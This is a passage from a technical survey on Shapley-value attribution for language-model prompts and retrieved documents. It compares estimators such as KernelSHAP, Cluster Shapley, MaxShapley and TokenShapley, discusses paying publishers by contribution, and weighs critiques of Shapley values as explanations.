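Deleting documents makes the effect of position harder to control. If a coalition leaves out the first four documents, the fifth moves to the top, so the coalition's value reflects the fifth document's new position as well as the missing text. A program must also use the same ordering rule for every coalition. If it adds documents to the prompt in the order of each random permutation, the same set of documents can have several values, and the Shapley formula no longer applies. Patel and colleagues shuffle the sources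 before each call, which prevents any document from benefiting systematically from its position but adds noise.

In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) randomised the order of the documents and found no such preference for early ones. They suggest that their prompts were too short for it to appear, since the documents averaged 50 to 90 words.

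### When another model rates the answer

A platform that pays for content may care more about the quality of its answers than about the probability of one wording. It can have the model write a new answer for each coalition and a second model rate it. In Ye and Yoganarasimhan's tests, GPT-4o rated each summary from 0 to 10 for how well it covered the relevant information. Eight reviews form 255 non-empty coalitions. Generating one summary and four ratings for each took 1,275 model calls.

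The four ratings were meant to reduce noise. Ye and Yoganarasimhan attribute 53% of the variance in the output to writing the summary and 47% to rating it. If those shares are for a single rating, averaging four removes about 35% of the total variance, and reducing the rest requires writing more summaries.

Averaging repeated scores can't correct the error when a judge reacts to irrelevant wording. In an example from Patel and colleagues, two answers both said that the writer Connie May Fowler was a memoirist and cited the same two memoirs. In all ten runs, the judge gave one answer 0.3 and the other 1.0. The answers came from sets of sources that differed by one irrelevant document, so that document appeared to change the score by 0.7.

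Such errors give small scores to documents that contributed nothing. For the methods that rate whole answers, Patel and colleagues therefore set every score below 0.05 to zero and rescale the rest. That is reasonable for ranking sources, but in a payment system it would also zero the scores of documents that made small contributions.

Using one model as both writer and judge could introduce another bias, since models may favour their own writing. Ye and Yoganarasimhan repeated the ratings with Claude as the judge and got similar Shapley values.

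### How do the standard estimators compare?

Three studies compare Shapley estimators on retrieved documents, all with so few documents that exact values were available.

Randl and colleagues keep the original answer fixed and measure the probability of each of its tokens given different sets of documents. They use probabilities instead of log-probabilities, so a name whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 0.8, while one whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds only about 0.01. A document's total score is the sum of its scores for all the answer's tokens. They recommend ten calls per document, or evaluating every coalition if that takes fewer calls.

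The PMCSHAP estimator reuses model calls. It runs the model on a set of coalitions, repeatedly draws small samples from the results, fits KernelSHAP to each sample, and averages the scores. Each sample includes coalitions and their complements. With 20 coalitions and 200 samples of ten, the scores were significantly closer to the exact values than those from KernelSHAP with the same kind of sampling. However, the test used five passages per question, which form only 32 coalitions. Running the remaining 12 would have given exact values, so the result is weak evidence of how the estimator would perform with 20 documents.

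Randl and colleagues also report that ContextCite was at most about half as faithful as the Shapley estimators. But they tested predictions for individual output tokens. ContextCite scores a whole statement, so they had to assign its scores equally to every token. ContextCite might do better in a test of the whole answer.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan compared permutation sampling, KernelSHAP and *truncated Monte Carlo* on 48 questions about 24 products. Truncated Monte Carlo is permutation sampling that ends a pass early when the summary's rating is close to its maximum (here, within 0.5 points of 10) and assumes that the remaining documents add nothing. It did better than the other two, probably because a few good reviews are often enough for a nearly complete summary. In a different setting, it could miss a misleading document that comes late in a pass and makes the summary worse.

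With few coalitions, all three estimators had mean errors above 0.4, compared with an average Shapley value of 1.08. Giving every review an equal share had an error of 0.33 and required no sampling. A platform that can evaluate only a few coalitions could therefore get less accurate values from an off-the-shelf Shapley estimator than from an equal split.

Patel and colleagues found that KernelSHAP was the strongest of the standard estimators, and report that Ikhtiyor Nematov and others reached the same conclusion in 2025. Their disagreement with Ye and Yoganarasimhan may come from different value functions, since truncation helps only if ratings level off before all the documents have been added. Given this disagreement, no single estimator is clearly best for retrieved documents.

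### Grouping similar documents before valuing them

The standard estimators ignore what the documents say. Ye and Yoganarasimhan's method, Cluster Shapley, uses the text to reduce the number of players:

1. Extract the information relevant to the query from each document and compute an embedding of it.
2. Group the documents so that no two in a group are further apart than a chosen limit, ε.
3. Join the documents in each group and compute exact Shapley values with the groups as players.
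4. Divide each group's value equally among its documents.

For a question about the quality of a game controller, setting ε = 0.05 put eight reviews into six groups, which reduced the number of subsets from 255 to 63. One group contained two reviews that praised the low price but gave few details about quality. Their exact values were 0.59 and 0.53, and the method gave both 0.58.

The table shows averages over the 48 questions. Each dollar amount is the $1.30 cost of exact values multiplied by the fraction of subsets the method used.

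| Method | Subsets rated | Cost per query | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1 | under $0.01 | 0.33 |
| Shares based on retrieval score | 1 | under $0.01 | 0.34 |
| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.70 | 5 | $0.03 | 0.23 |
| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.50 | 46 | $0.23 | 0.19 |
| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.30 | 97 | $0.49 | 0.16 |
| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.20 | 153 | $0.78 | 0.09 |
| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.01 | 196 | $1.00 | 0.04 |
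| Exact Shapley values | 255 | $1.30 | 0 |

The coarsest grouping is the best value, reducing error by about 30% compared with equal shares for about three cents. Accurate values are still expensive, because getting the error below 0.1 took 60% of the full calculation. With that much computation, the standard estimators were almost as accurate.

The reference values come from one summary per subset, with its ratings averaged and then fixed. The errors therefore don't include the random variation between summaries, and a second "exact" calculation would give somewhat different values. Ye and Yoganarasimhan also tested sets of 30 documents, but they had to use made-up values as the truth because nobody could compute the real ones.

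Grouping can change the scores even if the documents in a group are identical. In the bridge-and-tunnel example, A and B form one group and C another. Both groups are necessary, so each gets 1/2, and A and B split theirs equally. The final scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 instead of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, so C gets less credit for being the only source of its fact.

Grouping can cause a worse error when similar text has opposite effects. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1923" would probably have very similar embeddings, and a group containing both would split its credit equally between the right answer and the wrong one. Ye and Yoganarasimhan prove a bound on the method's error, but one term in the bound is the error from grouping itself. Without further assumptions, a user can measure that term only by computing exact values for some test queries.

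### Does the generator use what the retriever ranks first?

Paying by retrieval score was no more accurate than paying everyone equally, which suggests that how well a document matches the question is a poor guide to its contribution. Randl and colleagues studied this mismatch with two retrievers, three generators and ten documents per question. They call it *wasted retrieval* when the retriever's top document isn't among the k documents the generator relied on most, and *noise distraction* when the generator's most important document isn't among the retriever's top k.

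For k = 3, wasted retrieval ranged from 16% to 77.5% of questions and noise distraction from 15% to 83%. If the two rankings were unrelated, both rates would be 70%. The lowest rates, on questions with several answers from different Wikipedia passages, are much better than chance. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts such as a person's occupation, Llama and Qwen did no better than chance with either retriever, but Gemma had much lower rates.

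A relevant document can get little credit when other passages repeat its content or when the generator can answer without retrieval, so these figures don't necessarily mean that the retriever returned poor documents.

Randl and colleagues summarise the agreement in a single number, WARG. It counts a document as used if its share of the positive generator scores is more than 1.5 times an equal share, or 15% for ten documents. Then

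WARG = (average retrieval score of used documents − average of unused ones) / (the largest difference possible for that number of used documents).

Suppose four documents have retrieval scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the generator used the first and third. The used documents average 0.7 and the unused ones 0.5, a difference of 0.2. If the generator had used the top two, the difference would have been 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.5, so WARG is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

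Answers that contained a correct label were more than twice as likely to have a high WARG score as a low one on PopQA, and more than four times as likely on the questions with several answers. This could be because retrieval and answering both work better on easy questions. WARG takes no extra model calls once the generator scores exist, so it could help a developer find questions where the retriever's and generator's document scores don't match.

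### MaxShapley and the maximum game

MaxShapley avoids masked prompts altogether by replacing the model with a simpler game. One model splits the finished answer into key points, such as "the bridge opened in 1932". It then rates how well each source supports each key point, from 0 to 1. The value of a coalition is

v(S) = Σ over key points j of w(j) × the highest support score for j among the sources in S,

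where w(j) is the weight of key point j. Patel and colleagues give all key points equal weight in their tests. By additivity, a source's Shapley value is the weighted sum of its values for the separate key points, so the only problem left is to find the Shapley values of a maximum.

Suppose three sources support a key point with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Each source can be drawn as a bar from zero up to its score. The value of a coalition is the height of its tallest bar, which is also the total length covered by at least one of its bars. Any one bar that reaches a particular height is enough to cover it, so all the bars that reach it share the credit for that height equally.

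| Part of the scale | Length | Sources that reach it | Credit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | all three | 0.067 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 | the second and third | 0.15 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 | the third | 0.4 |

The first source gets 0.067, the second 0.067 + 0.15 = 0.217, and the third 0.067 + 0.15 + 0.4 = 0.617. Together they get 0.9, the value of the full set.

We can check the second source's Shapley value from the definition. The source adds 0.5 if it comes first, which has probability 1/3, and 0.3 if it comes after only the weakest source, which has probability 1/6. It adds nothing in the other orders, so its value is 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 1/6 ≈ 0.217.

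For m sources sorted from lowest score to highest, with s(0) = 0, the source in position r gets

φ(r) = Σ over k from 1 to r of [ s(k) − s(k − 1) ] / (m − k + 1).

Sorting m sources takes time proportional to m × log m, so sorting even thousands takes a fraction of a second. Lundberg and Lee's earlier method for the maximum game took time proportional to m².

The remaining cost is the ratings. Rating twenty documents for five key points takes 100 calls, and the model reads one document in each. At 500 tokens per document, that is 50,000 tokens, or 20 cents with Claude Opus 5.5, excluding the instructions and the text of the ratings. Rating all five key points in one call per document would reduce the reading cost to about four cents.

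Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions, each with six sources, in which two people had marked the relevant sources by hand. They compared the marked sources with an equal number of top-scoring sources using the Jaccard index, which is the number of sources in both sets divided by the number in either. On the MuSiQue questions, which need facts from two sources, MaxShapley had an average index of 0.88 and used 5.4% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values from a judge's ratings. KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar accuracy.

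Agreement with the judge-based Shapley values was weaker. MaxShapley reached a Kendall rank correlation above 0.5 on two of the three datasets, which Patel and colleagues call strong. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.5 means the two methods rank one in four pairs of sources in opposite order. KernelSHAP needed four to nine times as many tokens to match MaxShapley.

Part of the disagreement may come from the judge's errors, since MaxShapley matched the human labels better than the judge-based values did on two datasets. But people labelling relevant sources do much the same task as a model rating support, so the labels probably favour MaxShapley too.

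The scores also depend on how the model splits the answer. If key points have equal weights and the model splits one of an answer's two facts into two key points, that fact's share of the total weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3. In a smaller test on MuSiQue, removing a step that merges redundant key points raised the average Jaccard index from 0.76 to 0.89, but it slightly lowered the index on the other two datasets.

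The maximum misses some interactions between documents. In the bridge-and-tunnel example, it gives A, B and C scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, as clustering does, because each key point counts even if the other is missing. If one key point needs details from two sources, each source may support it only partially, and the maximum never combines them. A misleading document also can't get a negative score.

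### TokenShapley's nearest-neighbour game

*TokenShapley* uses a different substitute for the model. For every token in the retrieved text, it stores an embedding of the words before it in the sentence. To explain a response token, it embeds the question and the response up to that point, then finds the most similar stored embeddings. The players are the retrieved tokens. In the version used in the tests, a coalition's value is 1 if its token with the most similar embedding matches the response token, and 0 otherwise.

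Suppose the response token is "1932" and the three nearest tokens, in order of closeness, are "1932", "1923" and "1932". A coalition's value is 1 if its closest token is "1932" and 0 otherwise. The tokens' Shapley values are then 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The score for "1923" is negative because adding it to a coalition that contains only the second "1932" lowers the value from 1 to 0.

Computing these values takes time proportional to the number of tokens, or to the square of that number if several neighbours vote. As in MaxShapley, the values are exact for the game and require no masked prompts.

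The method is good at finding quoted facts. On 1,319 answers with marked sources, it chose the right passage 92.5% of the time with Llama 3 8B, compared with 83.9% for a method that compares the model's internal representations. On Wikipedia questions, its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was close to that of ContextCite using 256 masks (0.417 versus 0.412).

One test removed the top-ranked sentences from news articles and recorded how far the log-probability of the model's summary fell. With Llama, the drop was 1.01 for TokenShapley, 0.88 for ContextCite with 8 masks and 1.38 for ContextCite with 64. TokenShapley's nearest-neighbour game therefore gives some information about what influenced the model, but 64 masked prompts give more. TokenShapley also depends on exact matches, so a source that says "the early thirties" gets no credit for "1932". That may be why it did worst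 of the four methods compared by Trinh and colleagues.

### What could a payment be based on?

Ye and Yoganarasimhan propose that a platform share a fixed fraction of each query's revenue in proportion to the Shapley values. The values of the eight reviews in the controller example add up to 9. If the query earned 10 cents and the platform shared half, the best review, with a value of 1.83, would earn one cent, and the worst, at 0.17, about a tenth of a cent. Finding the exact values would cost 26 times the five cents being shared, and even the coarsest clustering would cost about half of the five cents.

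The games justify different payments. Scores like those of Randl and colleagues show that a document made the displayed answer more probable, which is the best evidence that the model used it. Ratings of new answers, as in Cluster Shapley, show that a document improves what the system can write. These ratings suit a platform that wants to reward useful content, but they don't explain the answer the user saw.

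MaxShapley's scores show only that a source supports the statements in the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this kind of attribution corroborative, and that label applies here even though the calculation uses Shapley values. A publisher could be paid for an article that the model ignored, which may be acceptable if the payment is for providing evidence, but the score is not proof that the article influenced the model. TokenShapley's scores have the same limitation and are most useful for showing where a particular name or number appears.

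Payment also gives owners a reason to manipulate the scores. Duplicating a page can raise an owner's total credit, although Ye and Yoganarasimhan argue that Shapley values discourage duplication because each copy gets less. For example, if two rival sites give the same fact, each gets 1/2. If one of them publishes a second copy and the retriever picks up all three pages, each page gets 1/3 and that site's total rises to 2/3. Clustering doesn't prevent this, because it divides a group's value equally among its pages.

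Under ordinary Shapley values, copying a document can reduce its owner's total. If A is the only source of the bridge's year and C the only source of the tunnel's, each gets 1/2, but a second copy of A reduces its owner's total to 1/3. In MaxShapley, a copy never reduces the owner's total if the ratings and weights stay the same, and it raises the total whenever a competing document supports the same point.

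Patel and colleagues suggest a variation that rewards sources for confirming each other, and warn that it could also reward copies. In one version, two sources that fully support a key point are together worth 1.5, and three are worth 2. A site with one rival would then raise its total from 0.75 to 1.33 by publishing a copy. The simplest defence is to treat owners, rather than pages, as the players. MaxShapley could do this by keeping only each owner's highest support score, though an owner could still register several sites under different names.

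The Shapley value also does not depend on what a document cost to produce. Ye and Yoganarasimhan point out that reporting from a war zone costs far more than covering a local film screening, but the two would earn the same if they improved answers equally.

A platform can reduce the cost by calculating scores for only a sample of queries, which Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest for subscription revenue. Exact values for a sample of 10,000 queries a month would cost $13,000, compared with $520 million for all queries. The sample would work well for popular documents, but a page that helps with one query in a million would have about a 1% chance of appearing in it. Most specialist sites with little traffic would therefore get nothing in a typical month, and a few would get far too much.

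## Is the Shapley value the right target for a language model?

Even if a program could compute exact Shapley values for any prompt instantly, a user would still have to decide whether those values describe the model's behaviour.

The main arguments for Shapley values are that sentences repeating a fact share the credit for it and that the scores add up to the whole effect. Leave-one-out scores have neither property.

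Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, gives a real example where the total matters. Language models had to choose between flight A, which costs $200 and takes five hours, and flight B, which costs $350 and takes two. The value function was the log-odds of answering "A", or log(p(A)/p(B)). Mohammadi then raised A's price by $150 and made ten small edits to the wording and layout, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at". The table shows the effects on Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, treating the ten edits as one player. (The edits' effects follow from the scores that Mohammadi reports for each edit.)

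| Order of changes | Price increase | Ten edits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price first | −3.25 | +1.25 | −2.00 |
| Edits first | −2.50 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−2.875** | **+0.875** | **−2.00** |

Testing each change separately on the original prompt gives −3.25 and +0.50, which add up to −2.75, while the Shapley values add up to the actual total of −2.00. Mohammadi ran every combination of the edits and the price change, and each one is a complete, readable question, so the Shapley values contain no sampling error and don't depend on broken text.

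Even exact Shapley values can hide large variation in an edit's effect. Putting both flights on one line raised the log-odds by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered them by 0.38 when it was the last of the ten, but its Shapley value was −0.08. Mohammadi also inserted "only" before the $200 in 1,024 wordings of the question. The word made the cheaper flight less likely in 429 of them, more likely in 347, and had no effect in 248. A reader could easily conclude from its Shapley value of 0.03 that the word does nothing. Permutation sampling records every marginal contribution, so a program can report how much they vary without extra calls.

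### Additive scores and joint effects

Suppose an answer needs three sentences, so the value is 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. Each sentence has a Shapley value of 1/3. The table compares the predictions from those scores with the best linear fit over all eight masks.

| Sentences kept | Number of masks | Actual value | Shapley prediction | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
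| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The squared errors of the Shapley predictions add up to 3 × 1/9 + 3 × 4/9 = 5/3. Always guessing the average value, 1/8, gives a total squared error of only 7/8. So

R² = 1 − (5/3) / (7/8) ≈ −0.90.

The best linear fit has a total squared error of 1/2 and an R² of about 0.43. Its coefficients are the Banzhaf values, 1/4 each, and its constant is −1/4.

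Most of the difference comes from the constant. Efficiency forces the Shapley predictions to be right for the empty and full prompts, which makes them too high for every prompt in between. Subtracting 3/8 from every prediction raises the R² to 0.38. Changing the constant is no longer enough when an answer needs more sentences.

| Sentences the answer needs | R², Shapley values | R², Shapley values with the best constant | R², best linear fit |
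|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 5 | −7.88 | −0.62 | 0.16 |

Repeated facts give the same figures, because "any one suffices" is the mirror image of "all are necessary".

This helps explain why SHAP's R² fell from 0.62 on reviews of 8 to 15 words to −17.31 on reviews of more than 1,000 words when Kang and colleagues tested SPEX. Estimated Banzhaf values scored 0.84 and 0.59 on the same reviews. Butler and colleagues cite SHAP's negative scores as a reason to compare ProxySPEX with the LASSO instead. Even exact Shapley values can have a negative R², as in the three-sentence example, where they score −0.90. Kang and colleagues call SHAP's result unsurprising because Shapley values are meant to add up to the total, not to predict the output for random masks.

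Sampling error probably also contributed, because the scores were KernelSHAP estimates. If each of n scores has an independent error of typical size e, the errors add about n × e²/4 to the mean squared error on uniform masks. For 1,500 words, errors a tenth as large as the value's standard deviation would lower R² by 3.75.

Sampling error is a less likely explanation for short prompts. HotpotQA prompts of 8 to 15 sentences have at most 32,768 coalitions, and the budget was more than 16,000 masks. SHAP's average R² was still −1.09, compared with 0.38 for Banzhaf values. R² has no lower limit, so a few prompts may have lowered the average, but the choice of target probably explains much of the gap.

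One reply is that scores of 1/3 each are the best additive fit under KernelSHAP's weights, so their poor performance on uniform masks matters only to someone who wants predictions for those masks.

That reply doesn't recover the missing information. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) uses a result from the game theorist John Harsanyi, which shows that the Shapley value divides every joint effect equally among the players involved. The example has one joint effect, of size 1, and each sentence gets a third of it, so a reader can't tell from the three scores that the sentences are useless separately.

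### Broken text and the choice of replacement

The Shapley value puts about a tenth of its weight on prompts that keep fewer than a tenth of the players. Such a prompt is ordinary if the players are documents, but if they are words, it is a string of fragments, and the model's output may have little to do with how it used the original text.

Three common ways to remove text are to delete it, change it, or replace it with a filler token, and each measures a different effect. Suppose the log-probability of "1932" is −1 with the original bridge sentence, −6 with the sentence deleted, and −9 with the year changed to 1923. The sentence's effect is then 5 compared with no date and 8 compared with a wrong one. A filler token also removes the date, but it leaves a gap that may itself affect the model's output.

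*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* tests whether altered film reviews are unusual for two versions of Gemma 2B, one fine-tuned to classify film reviews and one trained to follow general instructions. The test alters between 10% and 50% of the tokens in each review, starting with those that KernelSHAP ranks highest. An altered review counts as unusual if the model assigns it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original reviews.

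| Replacement | Unusual to fine-tuned model | Unusual to general model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.6% | 81.4% |
| Token for unknown words | 1.3% | 99.8% |
| Mask token | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| Blocked attention, text unchanged | 0% | 74.1% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 0.7–0.9% | 1.7–6.4% |

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) claims that replacing a word with a mask token avoids unfamiliar input, but the table shows that this isn't true of every model. The claim is more plausible for the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which was trained to generate text by predicting masked tokens, so mask tokens were constantly in its input. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) instead blocks attention to the missing tokens, because deleting them changes the positions of the remaining ones. But blocking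 attention also made most reviews unusual input for the general version of Gemma.

Unusual text doesn't necessarily produce wrong scores, and the evidence on how much the replacement matters is mixed. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attention scores and measured how often those tokens preserved a model's prediction better than random tokens did. For Llama 3.2, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, this happened 86.4% of the time when they deleted the other tokens and 42.6% when they replaced them with words from other examples. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the rate was about 77% with either method. Changing the replacement reversed the conclusion in 5 of 28 comparisons.

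Those tests didn't use Shapley values, and the closest evidence from work that did is more reassuring. Mohammadi calculated what share of the credit for Qwen 3.8 27B's choices went to the flights' prices and travel times, counting positive and negative scores alike. The median share was 19.1% with underscores as the filler, and it stayed between 16.4% and 24.6% with empty strings, random tokens or a different scale for the output. Individual scores can still change when the share is stable. For Mistral 7B, *SyntaxShap* reports little difference in faithfulness between blocking attention and inserting random tokens, and the ranking of the explanation methods stayed the same.

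Plausible replacements keep the text readable, but someone has to choose them. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo choose them by hand, for example replacing "earnings" with "financial statement". *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) has GPT-4o mini suggest neutral words, or uses antonyms from a database. With antonyms, the score for "strong" measures its effect compared with "weak", which may be much larger than its effect compared with no adjective. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) avoids choosing a single replacement by letting any token in the vocabulary fill the gap.

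A model's output may also change after an edit that alters nothing important. Inserting four invisible characters into Mohammadi's flight question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing every targeted edit with a harmless one. For attribution, a user could measure how much the value changes after a few harmless edits and distrust any score smaller than that change.

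### Do the general critiques apply to prompts?

Researchers objected to Shapley values as explanations well before anyone applied them to long prompts. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues argue that every way of handling missing features has a drawback. Replacing them independently of the remaining features can create unrealistic inputs. Filling them in based on those features keeps inputs realistic, but can give credit to a feature the model ignores.

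Deleting text avoids the second problem, because a sentence that never affects the model gets a value of zero, but rewriting text can bring the problem back. Suppose a prompt says that a bridge opened during Herbert Hoover's presidency, and the model ignores this and takes the year, 1932, from another sentence. When that other sentence is missing, a rewriting program is more likely to guess 1932 if it can see the sentence about Hoover. The Hoover sentence then gets credit for helping the rewriting program, even though the model ignored it.

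Kumar and colleagues also question the additivity axiom, which has no obvious meaning for many models. This objection is weaker for the log-probability of a fixed response, which is a sum over tokens. But their complaint that people can't tell from Shapley values what to change applies fully to prompts, because a Shapley value is an average over thousands of other prompts and may not match the effect of a particular edit.

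Blair Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general version of this complaint in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024). For flexible models such as neural networks, additive scores that sum to the total can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves near a given input. The theorem covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

The earlier two-sentence games show the same problem in a prompt. Two duplicate sentences have the same Shapley values as two sentences that are useful only together, so you can't tell from the scores what deleting one sentence will do.

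The theorem shows what can happen but not how often. In Mohammadi's tests, the Shapley values of most, but not all, edits had the same sign as the edit's effect both when it was made first and when it was made last. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question precisely and running the model to answer it. Measuring the effect of a single deletion this way takes two calls.

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to Shapley values on logical grounds. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. In *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability*, they construct classifiers in which relevant features get a Shapley value of zero and irrelevant features get a nonzero one.

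Both failures can occur in prompts. In the review phrase "never fails", both words are necessary to guarantee a positive verdict, but both have Shapley values of zero. For the opposite failure, suppose a model gives the right year whenever sentence A is present. Without A, it gives the right year only when sentence C, which contains a hint, is present and sentence B, which contains a wrong date, is absent. A guarantees the answer by itself, so B and C are irrelevant by this definition, but their Shapley values are −1/6 and 1/3, and A's is 5/6.

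Whether C's score is a mistake depends on what the score is meant to measure. C did nothing for the answer to the full prompt, but it could have produced the right year if A and B had been missing. In later work, Huang, Marques-Silva and their colleagues blame the value function, not Shapley's averaging rule. One alternative they consider gives a coalition a value of 1 only if it guarantees the prediction. A would then get all the credit in this example, and "never" and "fails" would get 1/2 each. For a long prompt, though, finding the value of one small coalition would require checking an enormous number of masked prompts.

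### Choosing a score for a particular use

A sentence's leave-one-out score is the right measure of what happens when that sentence alone is deleted. The table shows how much Shapley values can differ from such scores. The players in the flight question are the 49 words and line breaks of the whole prompt, including the instruction to answer "A or B". The table lists six of them, and positive numbers favour flight A.

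| Text | Shapley value | Effect when added alone | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| "$350" | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 |
| "A" in the instruction | 0.44 | 0.69 | −1.13 |
| "or" in the instruction | −0.72 | −0.12 | −3.06 |
| "B." in the instruction | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 |

Flight B's price matters a lot in the complete question, but its Shapley value is close to zero because a price means little when most of the other words are missing. The Shapley estimates took about 50,000 model calls, while the leave-one-out scores need 50.

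*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* also compares the two approaches, by having another model rewrite the highest-ranked tokens until the fine-tuned Gemma changed its classification. Up to 50% of the tokens could be changed. On short film reviews with one of the rewriting models, the average needed was 35.5% with a leave-one-out ranking, 44.1% with KernelSHAP and 44.6% with a random ranking. KernelSHAP may have done badly because it used too few samples, so exact Shapley values might still do better than a random ranking.

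A surrogate model is the better choice for predicting the effects of many different deletions, provided its training masks resemble those deletions. A surrogate trained on prompts with ten of 20 documents missing may predict poorly when an editor removes only one or two. The surrogate may also need interaction terms. In the three-sentence example, a single term for all three sentences predicts the result of every mask exactly.

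Shapley values are most useful when someone has to divide a total, such as a payment to publishers or the combined effect of several edits. The division is only as meaningful as the choice of players and the starting point. When Mohammadi combined the words of the flight questions into ten phrases, the median share of credit for the prices and travel times rose from 19.1% to 40.8%. When the prices and travel times remained separate and all the other text became one player, the share was 64.7%, with the same model and prompts.

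A low share also doesn't mean the model didn't use the evidence. On the flight question in the table, the prices and travel times received only 11.2% of the credit for Muse Glimmer. But in the ten questions where one flight was clearly better, all four models in the study chose it with a probability above 0.9. Most methods keep the question and instructions in every masked prompt, so these don't share the credit with the evidence.

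When an answer combines several facts, the user needs to know how the sentences that supply them interact. Three sentences with Shapley values of 1/3 each may contribute separately, repeat the same fact, or all be necessary. Each sentence's leave-one-out score would be 1/3 if they contribute separately, 0 if they repeat the same fact, and 1 if all are necessary. Comparing the Shapley values with the leave-one-out scores is therefore a useful first check that takes little compute.

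A user who has narrowed a long prompt down to a few candidate passages can test every combination of them. For five passages in the 100,000-token prompt, this takes 32 calls and costs about $13 with Claude Opus 5.5 if the rest of the text stays in place. Deleting the rest lowers the cost to a few cents and keeps duplicates there from hiding the passages' effects, but the test then shows only what the five passages can do on their own. With ten candidates and the other text kept, the test takes 1,024 calls and costs about $410. Kang and colleagues also warn that reading through large numbers of interactions by hand is slow.
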